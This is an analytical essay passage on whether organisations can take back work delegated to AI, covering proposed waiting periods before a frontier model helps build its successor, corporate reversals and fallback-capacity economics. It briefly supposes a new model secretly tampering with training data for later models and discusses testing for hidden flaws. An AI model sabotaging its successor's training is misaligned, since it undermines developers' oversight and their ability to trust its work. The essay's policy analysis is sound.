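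*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) accordingly recommends small experiments over a pause in development. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles 2026) proposes a similar two-stage approach. The regulator first chooses between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a sandbox (a restricted trial), then uses what it learns to release the system or withdraw it. For claims, a trial in a few offices could measure how fast adjusters lose skill, but not what happens to the supply of new adjusters when every insurer stops hiring them. For that harm, a regulator has to act on weaker evidence or accept a higher R.

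### Amodei's waiting period

AI companies face a similar choice when they use one model to help build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation to limit the speed of this process. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

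Anthropic says it will voluntarily wait 14 days as an experiment. According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), it can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

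Before a company delegates AI research by putting a new model to work on its successor, R is close to zero because the company can carry on with the previous model. Afterwards R could be very high. If the new model turned out to have tampered with training data, the company might have to discard every later model it helped build. The waiting period keeps R low while evidence comes in, much as keeping some adjusters at work could for the insurer.

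The amount of evidence that arrives during the wait depends on the tests. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw and testers have the same chance of finding it each day. The table shows how likely they are to find it before the wait ends.

| Average time needed to find the flaw | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 21% | 63% | 78% |
| 1 year | 4% | 15% | 22% |

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, ties the wait explicitly to testing. A company would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days it could use that model internally only for safety tests. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or when a task is very long.

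Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would instead rely on deployment, barring a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to build the next model. This is a persuasive reason not to use such a model internally, but it doesn't show that public use would reveal the relevant flaws. Patel accepts that released models might sensibly refuse to do frontier AI research, in which case the public would learn nothing about how they behave when they do it. Releasing a model can also cause irreversible harm, for example if someone uses it to make a biological weapon, although Patel would give companies time to build safeguards first.

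Other critics think the waits are too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but the proposed wait would not provide that unless the agency extended it substantially.

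*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar estimates from the same group. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research and development while trying to negotiate a slowdown with China.

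Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. Six generations of models with 14-day waits would add at most 84 days of delay. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure because Häggström generously assumes no progress during the waits. Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, and argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. A law that applied to every company would at least remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting alone, as a joint return would for insurers.

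These estimates measure how long the waits postpone powerful AI, which is the right test if society mainly needs time to prepare. They leave out what companies would learn while waiting. A two-month wait in which testers found a serious flaw could be worth more than a much longer wait without tests, as long as the company then kept the flawed model from working on its successor.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, and a waiting period is fairly easy to correct because an agency can lengthen or shorten it for the next model. To choose the right length, the agency would need to record when each serious flaw was found. If testers or users kept finding flaws after the wait had ended, the agency would have good reason to lengthen it.

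## Checking whether an organisation could return, and keeping it able to

Three years after delegating its claims decisions to AI, nobody at the insurer knows how many claims its staff could settle next Monday without it. The insurer may still believe that it could take the decisions back, because it has a manual, a list of former adjusters and a contract that lets it leave its supplier. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations benchmark their reversibility, which means assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if they started losing it faster. The most direct way to find out is to return the task to staff for a few weeks and measure the results.

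### A trial return

The insurer could run a trial in five steps, each of which can mislead.

1. **Name the task and the person who may order its return.** "Claims" is too vague to test, whereas "deciding water-damage claims under $20,000" is about right. Job descriptions are a poor guide to what a task involves. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz (2026), for *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, that companies often miss the work employees do beyond their formal duties. The person named may also have authority only on paper, for example if everything they know about the AI system's performance comes from the system itself.
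2. **List the people, records, equipment and permissions that the task needs.** A list can look complete while including an adjuster who now works in sales, records that only software can read, and a licence that has lapsed. It may also refer to procedures that nobody ever wrote down properly, a problem that experts described to Bussewitz in data processing and bookkeeping.
3. **Run the task without AI for a set time, such as four weeks.** Managers can make this easier than a real return by choosing a quiet month or calling in their best people. If adjusters about to retire do the work, the trial shows what the insurer can do this year but not in three years' time. If five offices take turns, the same dozen experts may travel to each one, and every office passes although the company could not return in all five at once.
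4. **Measure output, errors and days to recover.** Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each working day, and the adjusters settle 400 on the first day and 20 more on each day after that. They catch up with new arrivals after 30 days, by which time about 9,000 claims are waiting. A one-week trial would find them working at less than half the required rate, with little sign of whether they would ever catch up. Errors need a large sample. If the insurer rechecks 200 claims, a true error rate of 5% can appear as anything from about 2% to 8%, and payments to fraudsters may not come to light for months.
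5. **Repeat the trial every year with different staff.** If the same ten people take part each time, the results can stay level, or even improve as they get used to the trial, until six of them retire. The insurer should record when participants expect to leave as well as how they performed.

The AI system can keep working in the background during the trial, as long as the adjusters can't see its answers. The insurer can then also compare the adjusters' answers with the AI's on the same claims.

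Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure", the arrangements through which people discuss and settle questions together. A trial with claims files would not test the last of these. To test it, the insurer's board could have staff prepare the papers for one meeting without AI, then check whether those papers include options that the AI system had left out.

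### Firms that took work back

Few firms have published anything like a trial return, so most of the evidence comes from companies that reversed a decision to delegate. Starbucks made the best-documented full return of 2026. In September 2025 the chain introduced a tool that used tablet cameras to count milk and syrups across its North American stores. It often confused similar products, such as oat milk and dairy milk, and Starbucks retired it the following May. According to The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in*, staff went back to counting these items by hand, as they already did with other stock.

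Returning the counting to baristas was easy, probably because they still worked there and had never stopped counting, so Starbucks had nobody to recruit and little to teach. Delegating the task had been more trouble. In *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026), shift supervisor Carl Addison said that stores had to rearrange their storerooms for the tool, which took a lot of time. Starbucks took back this one task but still uses AI to sequence orders and assist baristas.

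Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course even sooner. In late July 2025 it said it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles after installing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. On 21 August, after a three-week review, it decided to keep them (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank had said the bot was cutting calls by 2,000 a week, but the union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones (ITPro, *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*).

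The bank admitted to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment had been wrong, and staff could stay, move to another role or leave. R was low because little time had passed, but ITPro reports that one employee of 25 years, who had helped test the bot's answers, chose not to come back. The bank's statement covered the jobs but did not mention removing the bot, so this was closer to a cancelled job cut than a full return.

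Klarna, a Swedish payments company, kept its chatbot and recruited human agents on a small scale, though journalists often describe it as having replaced the chatbot with people. In 2024 it said that the chatbot did the work of 700 agents, and in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that putting cost first had lowered quality. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new recruits were then two freelance agents in a pilot, and that a spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first". Klarna could add people easily because it had never stopped using them. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the pilot would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna was already paying through outsourcing firms.

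Ford also hired people to work with AI rather than replace it. Its chief operating officer says in TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* that the carmaker had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Over three years it hired 350 veteran engineers, who now lead design reviews, train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools. Ford still uses more than 1,000 AI cameras to inspect parts in 33 plants (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*).

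In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year before. The roughly 300 engineers it hired may deserve some of the credit, but Ford (2026) says the company also replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations and overhauled its software testing. The largest improvement was in infotainment, and Ford attributes it to software. For a model of return, it is more useful to know that some of the engineers had worked for Ford before and others came from its suppliers. A carmaker whose suppliers had delegated the same work would have had fewer people to hire.

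Surveys mix these situations together. *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (Information Age, 2026) cites a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, in which just under one in three American and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI said they later rehired for the same or a similar one. One of the most common reasons was that AI needed more human oversight than they had expected, which suggests that many of the new recruits supervise AI. Robert Half also earns money when companies rehire. For both reasons, the figure is a poor estimate of how often firms take a task back, and it excludes firms that tried to rehire and could not.

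That gap probably makes returning look easier than it is. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that develops employment tests, told Bussewitz that firms do not always publicise their reversals. A firm that wanted its staff back and failed to get them has even less to gain from publicity. Suppose 100 firms want to take a task back, and 40 succeed while 60 fail or never try. If 20 of the successful firms and three of the others make their experience public, news readers will see 20 successes in 23 cases, or 87%, when the true rate is 40%.

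Beaumont also says that many people do not want to return to an employer that laid them off, and that those who will consider it ask for more pay. Higher pay is an annual cost, so in a model it reduces the firm's gain from reversing the delegation. Signing bonuses and the cost of a longer search for staff are part of R.

### Why Waymo could stop in a day

Waymo took its driverless taxis off freeways much faster than an insurer could rebuild a claims team. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides that day in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix and Miami, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways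 after ban in California* (2026).

Passengers could still drive themselves, call a taxi with a human driver, or take a slower Waymo on city streets, though this last option did not return the driving to people. Nobody had to train freeway drivers first. Waymo did not have to pay for the human-driven alternatives, because other drivers and firms were maintaining them for their own reasons. If human taxi firms had closed and few adults still held a licence, the same order would have left many people stranded, and the state might have hesitated to give it.

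The speed of the pause is also little evidence that it will solve the problem. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and was resuming them by late July (Holt 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). This time California will lift its restrictions only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

### Industries that already have fallback rules

Some regulators require organisations to practise working without their usual systems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the electricity grid in the United States and much of Canada, requires operators to have a backup that can take over within two hours if they lose a control centre (standard EOP-008). Every year they must time the changeover and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. This is close to the trial described above, but it tests the loss of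 a building, and the backup centre may depend on the same kinds of software, so an operator can pass without anyone having worked by hand.

American hospitals in the Medicare programme must test their emergency plans twice a year. They have considerable choice of scenario, and a hospital that always rehearses for floods will learn little about how it would manage for a week without its diagnostic software.

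Airline pilots in the United States must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the aircraft type or an approved simulator. This kind of rule does more to maintain hand-eye skills than navigation or the ability to notice that something is wrong. Casner and colleagues found that hand-eye skills were mostly intact in working pilots, who also have regular simulator checks. A rule that counted the claims each insurance adjuster handled could have the same weakness if managers gave adjusters only simple claims.

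These rules show that regulators can make rehearsal routine. They are weaker evidence that rehearsal lowers R, because nobody exempts some hospitals or airlines from it to compare the results. They also deal mostly with sudden breakdowns, but if an AI system wrongly refuses 2% more claims each year, there is no obvious moment to switch to the backup.

### What each precaution reduces

Fallback capacity is the people, skills, records and equipment that an organisation keeps so it can do a task without AI. Different kinds reduce different parts of R.

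| Precaution | What it makes cheaper or easier | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved unaided practice | Retraining current staff | They leave, or practise only on easy cases |
| A parallel human team | Recruiting, training and handling the backlog | It is too small, or rivals hire its members |
| A retraining programme | Bringing back former staff and training new ones | Nobody experienced is left to teach |
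| Documentation | Learning procedures and finding records | It goes out of date or omits unwritten know-how |
| Replaceable components | Rebuilding systems | They fit another AI system but not a human user |
| Minimum human participation | Getting a return approved | People approve whatever AI proposes |

Reserved practice includes rules such as doing 20% of tasks without AI. Replaceable components reduce asset specificity. Minimum human participation hardly changes R, because it is meant to preserve the authority to order a return. Moon and Boudreaux would set the minimum separately for each domain, according to how much legitimacy and reversibility that domain needs.

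Each precaution is worth more when the others are in place. A retraining programme achieves little without experienced teachers, for example, and skilled adjusters can do little if they cannot read the records.

A parallel team can be quite small, because the first few people an insurer keeps are worth far more than the next few. Suppose an experienced adjuster can train two recruits in six months, and the recruits can then train others. The team triples every six months, so four adjusters become 108 in a year and a half. Starting with eight would save only about four months, but an insurer that starts with none has to find its first teachers elsewhere.

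### When fallback capacity pays for itself

Let m be the annual cost of fallback capacity, q the annual probability that the insurer will need to return, and D the amount by which the capacity cuts R. The capacity pays for itself when

qD > m

The discount rate does not appear because the insurer pays m and faces the risk q over the same years, so discounting shrinks both sides equally.

Suppose the insurer keeps four of its 100 adjusters, at a total cost of $400,000 a year. They settle real claims that AI would have settled for $160,000, so the net cost is $240,000. Keeping readable records and running the yearly trial cost another $160,000, which brings m to $400,000. If this capacity cuts R from $8 million to $3 million, D is $5 million. The insurer should pay for the capacity if q is above 8%, meaning that it expects to need to return more than once every 12.5 years.

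The test assumes that the insurer would return with or without the capacity, for instance because a regulator ordered it to. Suppose instead that a return is optional and would prevent $6 million of losses. Without the capacity, a return would cost $8 million, so the insurer would keep the AI system and lose $6 million. With the capacity, the insurer would return for $3 million. The capacity then saves $3 million, not $5 million, and q has to exceed about 13%.

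D also starts small, because the insurer could rehire most of its adjusters soon after dismissing them. If D grows towards $5 million at the same rate as know-how fades in the earlier example, it reaches about $1.1 million after one year. For a new, unproven AI system, q might be 20%. A board that looked only at the coming year would compare savings of $220,000 with a cost of $400,000 and decide against keeping the capacity. It would make the same decision until D passed $2 million, about two years after delegation, and by then many of the people it might have kept would be gone. Over the whole expected life of the delegation, however, the capacity saves $2.0 million and costs $1.6 million at a 5% discount rate. The board should therefore apply the test before it delegates, using totals for the whole period.

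The least reliable number is q, because there is no public record of how often firms need to take work back. An insurer that has just chosen an AI system is likely to guess low. Instead of guessing, the insurer can calculate m/D, which is 8% in the first example, and ask whether it is confident that q is lower than that.

### Why firms buy too little

An insurer that applies the test correctly still leaves out losses that fall on other people. Suppose a slow return would also cost policyholders $6 million, because they would wait months for money to repair their homes. Suppose too that the fallback capacity would prevent this loss. With D again at $5 million for the insurer, the capacity would save the insurer and policyholders a combined $11 million in each return.

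| Annual chance of needing a return (q) | Expected saving to the insurer | Expected saving to everyone | Result when m is $0.4m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.10m | $0.22m | Not worth buying |
| 5% | $0.25m | $0.55m | Worth buying, but the insurer does not |
| 10% | $0.50m | $1.10m | The insurer buys it |

The insurer goes without capacity that would be worth having whenever q is between 3.6% and 8%. If it can choose how many adjusters to keep, it will stop adding them when one more would no longer save it money, even though policyholders would benefit from a larger team.

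Other insurers can make the shortfall worse. If a fault in a widely used AI system forces the whole industry to return at the same time, rivals that kept no adjusters will try to hire the four. Each insurer therefore has a reason to keep none and rely on the others.

At q = 5%, a subsidy of just over $150,000 a year would persuade the insurer to buy the capacity. Making the insurer liable for slightly more than half of the policyholders' losses would have the same effect at no cost to the government, provided the insurer could pay. A regulator could also require the capacity, as the grid standard does for backup control centres. In each case, the regulator should judge insurers by their results in an unannounced trial rather than by how many adjusters they employ, since an insurer could otherwise qualify by employing four people who approve whatever the AI system proposes.
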